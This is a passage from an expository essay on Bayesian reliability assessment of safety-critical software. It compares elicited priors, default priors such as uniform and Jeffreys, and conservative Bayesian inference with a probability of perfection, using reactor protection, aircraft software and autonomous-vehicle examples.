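Defenders of elicitation have a reasonable answer to much of this, which is that they aren't trying to recover a single correct prior, because they don't think one exists. Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan (2005), in *Statistical methods for eliciting probability distributions*, acknowledge sceptics who think that elicitation cannot or should not be done, and reply that in practice it brings statisticians closer to their clients and to subject experts. O'Hagan stresses the written record, which lets other people see how the experts reached a distribution and decide whether to adopt it. Littlewood and colleagues make the same case for Bayesian networks, because in their experience the reasoning that links the evidence to a verdict is mostly in the assessor's head, and the documents tend to list the evidence without explaining how it supports the conclusion.

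This reply is strongest where people will rely on judgement anyway. The regulators of Sizewell B had to decide with or without a stated prior, and a record of each expert's probabilities would have answered most of the questions that Bishop and colleagues were left with. Stated beliefs can also be checked. Strigini and Fenton point out that a network of opinions implies predictions about a project, such as how many faults testers should find, and that an assessor can compare these with what happened.

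But a careful record cannot supply beliefs that the expert doesn't have. Bloomfield and colleagues mention the objection that "eliciting" a complete distribution assumes the expert already has one. Bishop and colleagues say it is hard to obtain even one or two points on such a distribution. O'Hagan notes that formal elicitation matters less when the data are strong, but critical systems rarely have such data. A reviewer can read why the experts chose a median of 0.0001, but the record will contain no reason for a 0.1% chance of a pfd above 0.001 if that figure came from the choice of a Beta distribution.

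Littlewood, Popov and Strigini suggest trying several plausible priors to see how much the answer changes and, if the assessor still cannot choose, adopting the most pessimistic one. For the expert in the table above, that would be the lognormal distribution. This advice is sound as long as the assessor has thought of all the plausible priors and has decided which claim the prior should be pessimistic about.

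## What does an uninformative prior assume about a system?

An assessor who doubts the experts' figures can use a formula to choose the prior instead. Statisticians call the result an uninformative, objective or default prior, and they use it to base the claim on the test results rather than on anyone's opinion. Several formulas are available, and they give nearly the same results when the record contains many failures. After a long test without failures, the two best-known ones differ by a factor of two in the expected pfd, and a third gives no answer. Each also implies beliefs about the system that few engineers would accept if they saw them written out.

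### Indifference and the uniform prior

The oldest formula comes from the principle of indifference, under which someone with no reason to favour any possibility should give them all the same probability. Each face of a die gets a probability of one sixth. A pfd can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so it gets the uniform prior. Thomas Bayes argued for this prior in an essay of 1763, and Laplace used it in 1774. According to a textbook chapter, *Reference prior for the binomial likelihood*, Bayes seems to have doubted this choice, which may partly explain why the essay did not appear in his lifetime.

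Under a uniform prior, the chance that the next demand fails is (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k failures in n demands, a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace applied it to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds were far greater for anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons. The assessor of a reactor protection system likewise has more than a count of failures, including design documents and the developers' history, but the rule uses none of this information.

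The uniform prior is very pessimistic about a new system. The expected probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 0.5, so an assessor who held this prior would expect the system to fail on half of its demands. The probability that the pfd is below 0.001 is only 0.1%. The figures are more extreme for autonomous vehicles, where the usual measure is the probability of a fatality event per mile (pfm). Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, take 1.09 × 10^−8 as the pfm of American human drivers in 2013. Under a uniform prior, the chance that a new vehicle is at least that safe is about one in 92 million.

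Some statisticians defend the uniform prior without referring to the pfd, which nobody can observe. They argue that an impartial person would consider every number of failures from 0 to n equally likely in n future demands. Only the uniform prior has this property for every n. This argument also makes the prior easy to check against what people believe. Before a test of 4,602 demands, the assessor would have to give no failures a probability of 1 in 4,603, the same as the probability of failure on every demand, and testers who believed that would not bother to run the test.

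A deeper problem is that indifference depends on the scale used to describe the system. The statistician R. A. Fisher made this objection in 1956, according to Agresti's lecture slides on the history of these methods. Suppose an assessor knows only that the pfd lies between 0.0001 and 1. Spreading probability evenly over that range gives a 0.09% chance that the pfd is below 0.001. But the assessor could equally describe the system by its average number of demands per failure, which lies between 1 and 10,000. Spreading probability evenly over that range instead raises the chance to 90%. Giving equal probability to each factor-of-ten interval makes it 25%. The principle of indifference does not determine which of the three to use.

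### Priors that work the same on every scale

The British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys looked for a rule that would lead to the same beliefs whichever scale the analyst started from. He made the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the data distinguish one value of the unknown from its neighbours. For a single demand the Fisher information is 1/(p(1 − p)), so the Jeffreys prior is

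f(p) ∝ p^(−1/2) (1 − p)^(−1/2)

which is the Beta distribution with a and b both equal to one half. It favours values near 0 and 1 because tests separate such values easily. Telling a pfd of 0.501 from one of 0.502 takes roughly 170 times as many demands as telling 0.001 from 0.002.

The rule works on every scale because it uses the square root of the Fisher information. When an analyst replaces the pfd with another measure of the same thing, the density must change by a certain factor to keep the probabilities the same. The Fisher information changes by the square of that factor, so its square root changes by the factor itself. A later approach, the reference prior, chooses the distribution under which the analyst can expect to learn the most from the data, and for a single pfd it gives the same formula.

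Under the Jeffreys prior, the probability that the pfd is below 0.001 is 2%, twenty times as high as under the uniform prior. The expected pfd is still 0.5, because the distribution is symmetric around that value. The chance that the vehicle matches human drivers rises from one in 92 million to about one in 15,000.

A drawback of this invariant prior is that it depends on how the testers planned to collect the data, because the Fisher information does. Suppose a system fails for the first time on its 1,000th demand. If the testers had planned to run 1,000 demands, the Jeffreys prior gives an expected pfd of 0.0015. If they had planned to stop at the first failure, the Jeffreys prior is instead proportional to p^(−1) (1 − p)^(−1/2), and the expected pfd is 0.0010. The system and the record are identical, so it is hard to see why the testers' intentions should affect anyone's view of the software.

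The third candidate is the Haldane prior, with density proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), or Beta(0, 0). The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that it correctly describes complete ignorance about a probability. His example was a chemist testing whether an unfamiliar compound dissolves in water. It will probably dissolve every time or never, so most of the weight belongs near 0 and 1. The Haldane prior is flat on the log-odds scale, which for small pfds is almost the same as giving equal weight to every tenfold range. There are infinitely many such ranges between 0 and 1, so the total weight is infinite, and statisticians call such a prior improper.

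Updating the Haldane prior on one success and one failure gives the uniform prior. An assessor can therefore read the uniform prior as complete ignorance plus the knowledge that the system can both succeed and fail. If the system has only succeeded, the Haldane posterior still has infinite weight near zero, so it gives neither an expected pfd nor a bound on the pfd.

An analyst can fix this by giving equal weight to each power of ten down to a lower limit and none below it, but then has to justify the limit. With a limit of 10^−6, the chance that the pfd is below 0.001 is 50% before any testing, and with a limit of 10^−9 it is 67%.

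### After a test without failures

After n failure-free demands, the expected pfd is 0.5/(n + 1) under the Jeffreys prior and 1/(n + 2) under the uniform prior. With 95% posterior probability, the pfd is below about 1.92/n under the Jeffreys prior and 3.0/n under the uniform prior. The table applies these formulas to the test of 4,602 demands and adds the two versions of the log-uniform prior, which weights powers of ten equally.

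| Prior | Confidence that pfd < 0.001 before testing | Chance of passing the test | Expected pfd after passing | 95% upper bound after passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.00022 | 0.00065 |
| Jeffreys | 2% | 0.8% | 0.00011 | 0.00042 |
| Log-uniform from 10^−6 to 1 | 50% | 35% | 0.000045 | 0.00021 |
| Log-uniform from 10^−9 to 1 | 67% | 57% | 0.000019 | 0.00010 |

The highest expected pfd is nearly twelve times the lowest. The two log-uniform priors differ only in their lower limit, which no test of this length could check, yet this difference changes the expected pfd by a factor of more than two.

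Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object that symmetrical default priors such as the uniform and Jeffreys put half of their probability on values above 0.5, which is absurd for most rare events. The objection is fair, but the probability above 0.5 has almost no effect on the estimate after a long test without failures. A system with a pfd above 0.01 has less than one chance in 10^20 of passing 4,602 demands, so cutting off the uniform prior at 0.01 would give practically the same posterior. The choice of units also matters little, for a similar reason. Once a vehicle has made many trips, a uniform prior on the chance of a fatality per 100-mile trip gives almost the same per-mile estimate as a uniform prior on the pfm.

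Winkler and colleagues' second objection is more serious. After a test with no events, the result still depends on the prior's shape near zero, which for a Beta prior depends on a. They varied a from 0 to 1, with b equal to a, and computed the 95% upper bound on the event's probability after 167 event-free trials. The bound ranged from arbitrarily close to zero to 1.8%. The top of the range rose to 13.3% with only 20 trials and 23.8% with 10. They conclude that nobody can call the analysis objective when the accepted default priors disagree this much.

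The same thing happens with failure rates per hour. A Gamma prior with a = 1 and b = 0 gives a system that has run without failure an even chance of surviving as long again. For other values of a, the chance is 2^(−a). Jeffreys' rule gives a = 1/2 when testers count failures over a fixed period, which makes the chance 71%. With a = 0, the prior doesn't depend on whether time is measured in hours or minutes, but the chance is undefined. The ratio between the chances for a = 1 and a = 1/2 grows over longer periods. The chance of surviving a further period a thousand times as long as the first is 0.1% for a = 1 and 3.2% for a = 1/2.

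Disagreements of this size can change a decision. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000, and the test detects 99.9% of cases. The probability that Casey was ill depended mainly on the test's false-positive rate, but no false positives had been recorded. A uniform prior on that rate gives Casey a 5% chance of having the disorder, and a Jeffreys prior gives 9%. As the prior's first parameter, a, shrinks towards zero, the chance approaches 100%. Winkler and colleagues asked medical experts about the test and settled on a Beta(1, 999) prior, which gave 5.3%. This is close to the uniform result because both priors have a = 1 and the 13,000 observed negatives outweigh the 999 imaginary ones in the experts' prior.

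### Too optimistic or too pessimistic

Because the uniform prior is so gloomy about a new system, people often take it for the cautious choice. A small example shows why that is unsafe. After 4,602 failure-free demands, the uniform prior gives 99% confidence that the pfd is below 0.001. Now take an assessor who thinks the system has a pfd of either 0.0011 or 0.0001 and gives the worse value a probability of 90%. The chance of passing the test is 0.0063 in the first case and 0.63 in the second. Bayes' rule then gives

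0.1 × 0.63 / (0.1 × 0.63 + 0.9 × 0.0063) = 0.92

so the assessor is 92% confident in the bound and sees an 8% risk where the uniform prior gives 1%.

Before the test, this assessor's confidence in the bound was 10%, a hundred times the 0.1% implied by the uniform prior. The order reverses after the test because the two priors differ in how they distribute the probability that the system misses the bound. Under the uniform prior, nearly all of that probability is on terrible systems, which the test easily rules out. Only 0.1% of the total probability lies between 0.001 and 0.002, the range of systems that narrowly miss the target and might still pass. Under the two-point prior, all of the assessor's doubt lies in that range. Even if the two-point prior is unrealistic, any engineer who suspects that a system just misses its target is in a similar position.

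The uniform prior's pessimism can also do harm because, like every Beta prior, it gives zero probability to a pfd of exactly zero. An assessor who uses a Beta prior is therefore certain that the system will eventually fail, however long it has run without failure. In *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2024) credit Jeffreys with noticing more than a century ago that a clean record may call for a positive probability at exactly zero, and they propose a new way of assigning one. In reliability, this is the probability of perfection, the probability that the system has no fault that could cause a failure in its intended use.

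Suppose an assessor gives perfection a probability of only 1% and spreads the other 99% uniformly over all pfds. After 4,602 failure-free demands, the probability of perfection is 98%. The test provides much weaker evidence than this figure suggests. The probability rises so far because the uniform part of the prior gives an imperfect system only 1 chance in 4,603 of passing. If the assessor had instead thought that an imperfect system would have a pfd of about 0.0001, the same test would have raised the probability of perfection from 1% to just 1.6%. The prior probability placed on pfds above 0.5, which did no harm in the simple estimate, contributes much of the error here.

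Default priors can also be far too pessimistic. Winkler and colleagues discuss a contrast agent, a substance given to patients before an X-ray, that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 people. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. With a uniform prior, the expected risk of the new agent is 0.59%, about four times that of the old one. With a Jeffreys prior, it is about twice that of the old one. A hospital that followed either figure would keep the old agent. Yet if the two agents were equally safe, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients, so the data give no reason to think the new agent is riskier, and the higher estimates come entirely from the priors.

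They recommend an informative prior. Their imagined expert expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and is 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits both judgements, and after the 167 patients the expected risk is 0.022%. This is better in principle, but the fitted prior also has a hidden assumption. Its median is about 1.4 × 10^−9, so the expert would have to think it more likely than not that the agent harms fewer than one patient in 700 million. Nobody asked the expert about that, and it greatly lowers the expected risk. An assessor who rejects default priors still has to check the shape of the replacement near zero.

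### Systems made of parts

An assessor can apply a default prior to each part of a system or to the whole, but the two choices contradict each other. For example, a system with ten components in series works only if they all work. If the components fail independently and each has a uniform prior, the expected reliability is 1/2 for a component and (1/2)^10, or 1/1024, for the system. The probability that the system's pfd is below 0.001 is then about 3 in 10^37, compared with 1 in 1,000 under a uniform prior on the whole system.

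Putting the uniform prior on the whole system instead also leads to a contradiction. If the assessor treats the ten components alike, each must have an expected reliability of 93% and a 53% probability of a pfd below 0.001, which is quite a favourable opinion of every component for someone who claims to know nothing about the system.

More testing does not remove the difference. After n system demands without a failure, every component has also succeeded n times. An assessor who treats the system as a whole gets an expected pfd of 1/(n + 2), while one who works component by component gets almost exactly ten times that. After 4,602 demands, the two values are 0.00022 and 0.0022. This is a serious difficulty for software, because nobody can say how many components a program has.

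The error becomes dangerous when a system has redundant channels. Suppose a system has ten channels and works as long as any one of them does. A uniform prior for each channel, with independent failures, gives an expected system pfd of 1/1024 and 84% confidence that it is below 0.001. The assessor reaches the reliability demanded at Sizewell B without running any tests. The assumption of independence is partly responsible. Daniels and Tudor recall an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs substantially more often than expected. But the uniform prior also contributes, because a vague prior for each of the ten channel pfds implies a confident prior for their product, the system pfd.

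The estimated pfd can also depend on how many kinds of failure the testers distinguish. In 1847 Augustus De Morgan extended Laplace's rule to trials with more than two outcomes by treating every combination of their probabilities as equally likely. If testers record only success or failure, the expected pfd after n successes and no failures is 1/(n + 2). If they distinguish four kinds of failure, it becomes 4/(n + 5). Tuyl (2017), in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, prefers this uniform prior to the "overall objective" prior, finding the latter inadequate when some outcomes have never occurred. The uniform prior may well be the better of the two, but its estimate still depends on how the testers classify failures.

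### The case for a fixed rule

Defenders of default priors know most of these difficulties and have good reasons for using such priors anyway. *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis* (Berger, 2004), the best known defence, urges statisticians to accept formal objective methods with confidence but to be more careful with casual ones. Casual methods presumably include using a log-uniform prior with a lower limit picked for convenience.

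Impartiality matters most when the parties don't trust each other. Berger (2006), in *Rejoinder*, compares this situation to a trial. As Berger understands American law, an expert witness may not tell the court how probable the defendant's guilt is, only how strong the evidence is. The expert could do this with a Bayes factor, the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds on a claim. Objective methods let the expert report the strength of the evidence and leave prior opinion to the court. Berger would still allow an established distribution, such as the known frequency of a genetic trait in a population.

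A safety regulator has a similar problem if a supplier may choose the prior. Strigini and Fenton's example showed that a belief in a good development process can be worth 10,000 failure-free tests, so the supplier has an obvious reason to exaggerate. A default prior removes that temptation and lets the regulator hold every supplier to the same standard.

In *Science, subjectivity and software*, a reply to Berger, O'Hagan (2006) calls objective Bayesian methods a "dangerous heresy". O'Hagan admits that the wording is deliberately dramatic and grants that weakly informative priors have their uses. Kadane (2006) objects to "one-size-fits-all" analysis that ignores its intended use. In Kadane's view, having to state a personal prior makes statisticians study the subject in depth and so do better science. Zhao and colleagues raise the objection most relevant to safety, which is that a complete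 prior chosen for convenience adds assumptions the assessor cannot justify.

The courtroom comparison fails for the same reason. If a system handles the usual 4,602 demands without failure, the odds that its pfd is below 0.001 are multiplied by about 99,000 under the uniform prior and by 100 under the two-point prior from the earlier example. These Bayes factors differ, even though the test is the same, because "below 0.001" and "above 0.001" each cover many possible pfds, and the strength of the evidence depends on how the prior spreads probability among them. An expert who wants to report only the data can give the chance of passing the test for each pfd, which is the likelihood and uses no prior.

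The argument that an uninformative prior prevents manipulation is stronger, provided that the regulator prescribes the prior, the boundaries of the system and the test plan in advance. Otherwise, a supplier can halve the expected pfd by switching from the uniform to the Jeffreys prior, and can cut it tenfold by describing ten components as one system. Jeffreys himself came to regard such priors less as descriptions of ignorance than as conventions that scientists agree on. A regulator can use a 99% result reached by convention as a score for comparing suppliers, but should not conclude from it that the system has only a 1% chance of missing its target.

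### Long-run accuracy

Another defence of default priors is that they do well in repeated use. Ideally, an assessor who computes many 95% bounds would find that about 95% of them hold. Statisticians have known since the 1960s that the Jeffreys prior comes close to this for problems with one unknown quantity and plenty of data. Draper (2006), in *Coherence and calibration*, finds that diffuse priors are well calibrated in some problems but not in others, so that using them is a matter of judgement.

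The Jeffreys prior performs poorly in some cases, including highly reliable systems. Suppose testers run 1,000 demands on a system with a pfd of 0.002. They have a 13.5% chance of seeing no failures, in which case the Jeffreys bound is 0.0019, below the true pfd. The bound therefore fails nearly three times as often as the intended 5%. The uniform prior does much better. Its bound after a test with no failures is 0.0030, and a system with a higher pfd has at most about a 5% chance of getting through such a test without failing.

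The density of the Jeffreys prior rises without limit as the probability of failure on demand approaches zero, so it adds weight to the conclusion that a clean record already suggests. This is probably the best technical argument for the uniform prior over its rivals. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) also supports the uniform prior among the uninformative candidates. An assessor who must use a default prior after a test without failures should therefore choose the uniform one.

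A regulator cannot tell from good long-run accuracy, or from classical confidence, how likely it is that a system that has passed is bad. That depends on how common bad systems are among those that suppliers submit, and no default prior contains this information.

### Default priors in official guidance

Regulators and standards bodies use these methods. Zhao and colleagues include the Jeffreys prior in their comparison because it is suggested in regulatory guidance, namely NUREG/CR-6823, the NRC's handbook on estimating parameters for risk assessment. The recommendation is often sensible in a nuclear plant, where pumps and valves of the same type face many demands and sometimes fail. After 10 failures in 10,000 demands, the expected pfd is 0.0011 with a uniform prior and 0.00105 with Jeffreys, a difference too small to affect a decision. The recommendation is much weaker for protection software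 with no observed failures, where the two estimates differ by a factor of two.

Risk analysts also have a variant of the Jeffreys prior that keeps its shape near zero but lets them choose the mean. For a mean of 0.001, it is close to Beta(0.5, 499.5). This removes the absurd expectation of failure on half of all demands, and raises the chance of passing a test of 4,602 demands from 0.8% to a more believable 31%. Although the prior looks more reasonable, it gives no new reason to trust the result. The expected pfd after passing hardly changes, from 0.00011 to 0.00010, because a is still one half.

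The classical method used in IEC 61508 gives much the same numbers. An annex to the standard, which is informative rather than binding and is reproduced by Daniels and Tudor, lists 4,600 failure-free demands as the number needed to support SIL 2 at 99% confidence. SIL 2 requires a pfd below 0.01, which 460 failure-free demands would be enough to support at that confidence. The annex's figure is ten times as large, enough to support a pfd of 0.001, and this margin is a safeguard that none of the default priors offers. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the system just misses SIL 2, with a pfd of 0.011, and assigns the other 10% to a pfd of 0.001. A system with a pfd of 0.011 has less than one chance in 10^20 of completing 4,600 demands without failure, so a clean test would remove practically all of the assessor's doubt.

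## What can be concluded from one or two justified beliefs?

An assessor who cannot justify a full prior may still be able to justify a partial prior, such as 99% confidence that the pfd is below 0.0005. Infinitely many complete priors are consistent with a partial prior, and they lead to different posteriors. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) takes the least favourable result across all of them, and the prior that produces it is called the worst-case prior. The assessor does not have to choose the rest of the distribution, so the safety claim cannot depend on a convenient choice.

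### One belief and no tests

Bishop and colleagues introduced the method in 2011 with the simplest case. An expert has confidence 1 − x that the pfd is no greater than y, leaving a doubt of x, and states no other belief. The assessor wants to know the probability that the system fails on the next demand, which is the expected pfd.

To find the highest expected pfd that the expert's statement allows, put all the belief at the worst permitted values. The confidence 1 − x goes at y, and the doubt x goes at 1, which describes a system that always fails. The expected pfd is then

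y(1 − x) + 1 × x = x + y − xy

Every other prior consistent with what the expert believes gives a pfd lower than x + y − xy. The expert can therefore use x + y − xy as if it were the true pfd in the safety case for the whole plant, and any error will overestimate the pfd.

This formula can be used to check the informal argument at Sizewell B that reasonable confidence in a pfd below 0.0001 was enough to treat 0.001 as the true value. With y = 0.0001, the bound equals 0.001 when x is 0.0009, so the expert needs 99.91% confidence that the pfd is below 0.0001. An expert with 99% confidence gets a bound of 0.0101, about ten times 0.001.

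Lowering y does not help much, because the bound cannot be smaller than the expert's doubt. Even an expert who is 99% sure that the system never fails gets a bound of 0.01. Bishop and colleagues found this result disappointing and thought it unlikely to be of practical use.

### Adding a test without failures

Almost all of that bound comes from the possibility that the system always fails, which a single success rules out. After n demands without a failure, the worst-case prior still has only two points. It puts probability 1 − x at y, as before, but the doubt x moves from 1 to some lower value z. Bayes' rule then gives an expected pfd of

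[y(1 − y)^n (1 − x) + z(1 − z)^n x] / [(1 − y)^n (1 − x) + (1 − z)^n x]

This crude prior is the worst because any other prior can be reduced to one point on each side of y without making failure on the next demand less likely. Replacing the part of a prior below y with a single pfd that has the same chance of passing n demands leaves the overall chance of passing the test unchanged. But the chance of passing n + 1 demands falls or stays the same, by Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions. Failure on the next demand after a passed test is therefore at least as likely as before. When belief covers a range of pfds, passing the test shifts it towards the lower ones and so makes the next failure less likely, but belief in a single pfd cannot shift in this way. The same argument applies above y.

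In the worst case, the lower point is at y. Moving it up towards y raises the expected pfd, both because the pfd at that point is higher and because a system with that pfd is less likely to pass the test, which leaves more of the posterior probability on z. Moving z up also makes the pfd at that point higher, but it leaves less of the posterior probability there, because a system with that pfd is less likely to pass. The expected pfd is highest when z is close to y + 1/n.

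In Bishop and colleagues' example, the expert is 99% confident that the pfd is below 0.0005. The bound is 0.010495 before testing and falls to 0.000573 after 50 failure-free demands. The table also gives the bound for two other test lengths.

| Failure-free demands | Worst place for the 1% doubt | Bound on the chance that the next demand fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.010495 |
| 10 | 0.092 | 0.00085 |
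| 50 | 0.020 | 0.000573 |
| 1,000 | 0.0015 | 0.000504 |

Seven successes are enough to bring the bound below 0.001, but even 50 provide little evidence about a pfd of 0.001. A system with that pfd has a 95% chance of passing 50 demands, against 98% for one with a pfd of 0.0005. The short test only rules out a very unreliable system, and the rest of the reassurance comes from the expert's 99% confidence.

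### The probability of perfection

This bound never falls below y, however long the test. Even if the system handled ten million demands without failing, the expert could not claim a bound below 0.0005. The expert has not said how the 99% is distributed between 0 and 0.0005, so the worst-case prior puts all of it at 0.0005. Values below 0.0005 then have zero prior probability, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero because it only rescales the prior.

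Bishop and colleagues suspect that an expert would find this too conservative and would say that every pfd below y is possible. That would not lower the bound, because the probability assigned to values below y could be arbitrarily small. The expert could instead state a confidence in a lower figure, such as 0.00001, and the bound would then approach that figure as testing continued. But this requires judging the extreme tail of the distribution, which experts do badly.

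Bishop and colleagues prefer to ask for the probability of perfection, written here as P0, which is the probability that the pfd is exactly zero. It forms part of the expert's confidence 1 − x, so the probability at y falls to 1 − x − P0. The formula for the bound becomes

[y(1 − y)^n (1 − x − P0) + z(1 − z)^n x] / [(1 − y)^n (1 − x − P0) + (1 − z)^n x + P0]

Suppose the expert still has 99% confidence in 0.0005 but now gives perfection a 50% probability. The bound is 0.00032 after 50 failure-free demands and 0.00019 after 1,000, and it keeps falling towards zero.

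Passing tests makes perfection more probable, because a perfect system passes every test and an imperfect one may not. A system with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.0005 has a 61% chance of passing 1,000 demands and a 10% chance of passing 4,602. If a system were either perfect or had this pfd, and each possibility had a prior probability of 50%, the probability of perfection would rise to 62% after it passed 1,000 demands and 91% after 4,602.

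Experts may also find perfection easier to judge than a tiny pfd, since it is closer to what developers and reviewers try to achieve. DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for Level A, the most critical, and 26 for Level D. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, point out that meeting these objectives mostly involves examining requirements, specifications and code, not running the program and counting failures. This can make an assessor more confident that no faults remain, but it does not measure how often a remaining fault would cause a failure. Bishop and colleagues imagine an expert who reasons that a system does something very simple, has a simple design and has passed some formal verification, so the developers may have got it completely right. Such reasoning is easier to defend than a claim that a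 system is too complex to be correct but will fail only once in ten million demands.

A belief in perfection also carries over to a new setting more easily. The pfd changes whenever some kinds of demand become more common, but a perfect system stays perfect as long as the range of demands and the required responses stay the same. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, give this as one of the main advantages of a belief in perfection. They also acknowledge that nobody can be certain an earlier product was perfect, only that it has not failed so far. Where necessary, they suggest replacing zero with a pfd very close to zero, in which case the prediction still holds for a long but limited time.

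The probability of perfection is also useful for systems with two redundant channels. An assessor cannot just multiply the channels' pfds, because the channels may tend to fail on the same demands. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found that if one channel is conventional and the other is so simple that it may be perfect, the assessor can multiply the first channel's pfd by the probability that the second is imperfect. If the first has a pfd of 0.001 and the second has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system's pfd is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or 0.00001. The calculation pessimistically assumes that an imperfect second channel fails whenever the first one does. It also treats both numbers as known, so an assessor who is uncertain about them needs a further margin.

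### Can testing confirm perfection?

For a two-channel system, the assessor needs the probability of perfection itself, and here failure-free testing helps much less. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, looked for the lowest posterior probability of perfection that agrees with a stated P0 and a stated confidence in y. The worst-case prior now puts the imperfect systems below y at a pfd just above zero, where they pass practically every test. The result is

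P0 / [1 − x + x(1 − y)^n]

An expert might give perfection a probability of 50% and have 99% confidence that the pfd is below 0.001. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the probability of perfection is then at least 50.3%. After 100,000 it is at least 50.5%, and more testing cannot raise this lower bound because no test can distinguish a perfect system from an almost perfect one. The earlier bound on the expected pfd can still fall towards zero, because an almost perfect system is very unlikely to fail on the next demand.

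Zhao and colleagues respond by excluding priors that no reasonable assessor would hold. An assessor might believe there is a 50% chance of perfection, but would hardly believe there is a 20% chance that the pfd is exactly 0.1234. The assessor has to rule out such priors before seeing the test results. To illustrate, Zhao and colleagues require the imperfect part of the prior to be a Beta distribution that does not peak at both ends. With this restriction, the lowest probability of perfection they found in the same example is 78% after 10,000 demands and 96% after 100,000.

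These figures are far more useful, but they depend on a Beta shape, the kind of assumption that conservative inference is meant to avoid. Zhao and colleagues presented the Beta family only as an example and had no proof that they had found its worst member.

### Surviving a whole lifetime

Operators usually want a safety system to get through its entire life without failing. Strigini and Povyakalo reason that a perfect system survives any number of demands, so the chance of survival is at least P0, the probability that the system is perfect. If P0 is 90%, the system has at least a 90% chance of surviving, whether it faces 10,000 demands or 10 million. Without a belief in perfection, a 90% chance of surviving 10,000 demands would require a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about 0.00001.

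A regulator would also want to know what happens if the system is not perfect. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine aircraft software that has a 90% chance of containing no catastrophic fault but otherwise causes a catastrophe on 1% of flights. Few people would accept it. Testing helps because it makes such a high failure rate unlikely. After n demands without a failure, suppose an imperfect system has pfd q. The chance of surviving m more demands is

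[P0 + (1 − P0)(1 − q)^(n + m)] / [P0 + (1 − P0)(1 − q)^n]

The assessor does not know q, so Strigini and Povyakalo use the value that minimizes the chance of survival. This value lies between 0 and 1, away from both ends, because a system with q close to 1 would have failed the test and one with q close to 0 will probably survive. They prove, by the same kind of substitution as in the two-point argument above, that no other distribution of q gives a lower chance of survival.

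When the future period is as long as the test, the lowest chance of survival is 2√P0/(1 + √P0). For example, if a fleet of cars has run for a year without a failure of some safety system, and the assessor initially gave perfection a probability of 50%, the chance of another year without failure is at least 83%. With an initial probability of 90%, it is at least 97%. The guarantee is stronger for a protection system that has passed 1,000 tests and is expected to face only 100 demands in its lifetime. With P0 at 90%, its chance of surviving them all is at least 99.6%. As the future period becomes much longer than the test, the guarantee falls towards P0.

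Rushby and colleagues think this kind of reasoning explains how aircraft certification works. Regulators expect no catastrophic failure in the whole life of an aircraft type, which may mean 100 million flights or more, but they certify the type after perhaps 1,000 test flights. That is far too few to support a claim about the type's whole life, but it may be enough to support one about the first six months, when only a few aircraft are in service. If nothing goes wrong, that experience supports a claim about the next six months, with a larger fleet. As Salako and Muhammad recount, Peter Bishop and co-workers later formalised this approach for autonomous vehicles, so that each stage of deployment depends on a conservative prediction over a limited future period.

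Proceeding in stages limits the number of people exposed before a problem appears, but it does not improve the odds at the start. An assessor who gives the software a 90% probability of perfection must still allow for nearly a 10% chance that it fails at some point in the life of the type. Rushby and colleagues presented their account as a hypothesis and proposed asking certifiers whether they found it plausible.

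### When one failure occurs

A single genuine failure proves that the system is not perfect, so the probability of perfection drops to zero. The assessor has stated no other belief about the pfd, so the worst-case prior can place it arbitrarily close to 1. Critics could reasonably call this method fragile, because the guaranteed chance of survival then becomes zero even if the failure came after a million successes.

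Strigini and Povyakalo accept the description but regard it as an advantage. When a product with a reputation for being free of design faults fails, its owners normally take it out of service and investigate. They may repair it, which creates a new product that needs a new prior. They may also find that the design did not cause the failure, or that the fault is triggered rarely enough to tolerate. In each case they need a new argument, because the old one relied on there being no fault.

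This is a good answer for a reactor protection system but less satisfactory for a car, since a large fleet will have some accidents even if its designers did excellent work. It also leaves open how to choose the new probability of perfection after a repair. The developers' methods have just let a fault through, which is a reason to give them less credit in the next assessment.

### Confidence in a bound when failures happen

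*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) extends conservative inference to records that contain failures. It also calculates posterior confidence that the failure rate is below a bound b, instead of the expected failure rate. The assessor believes with probability θ that the rate is no higher than an engineering target ε, which is stricter than b, and is certain that it is no lower than some limit L. For a road vehicle, L might be 10^−15 fatality events per mile, because a tyre or an engine can fail on a motorway even if the software is perfect.

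After k failures in n trials, the lowest posterior confidence that the rate is below b is

θ u^k (1 − u)^(n − k) / [θ u^k (1 − u)^(n − k) + (1 − θ) v^k (1 − v)^(n − k)]

Here u is a failure rate between L and ε, and v is a failure rate of at least b. The formula is Bayes' rule for a prior with probability θ at u and 1 − θ at v.

The proof starts with an arbitrary prior and makes it worse for the claim in steps. First, it replaces the prior with three points, one below the target (u), one between the target and the bound, and one above the bound (v), without changing the posterior confidence. Any probability between the target and the bound helps the claim, so the proof moves it above the bound, which leaves two points. It then moves u to where the record is least likely and v to where it is most likely.

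If there are no failures, u is the target and v is the bound. Suppose the target is a pfd of 0.0001 and the assessor wants 99% confidence that the pfd is below 0.001. If θ, the prior confidence that the target is met, is 90%, the assessor needs 2,663 failure-free demands. If θ is 50%, the assessor needs 5,103. The classical calculation requires 4,603, so conservative inference can require less testing when the assessor's prior confidence is high.

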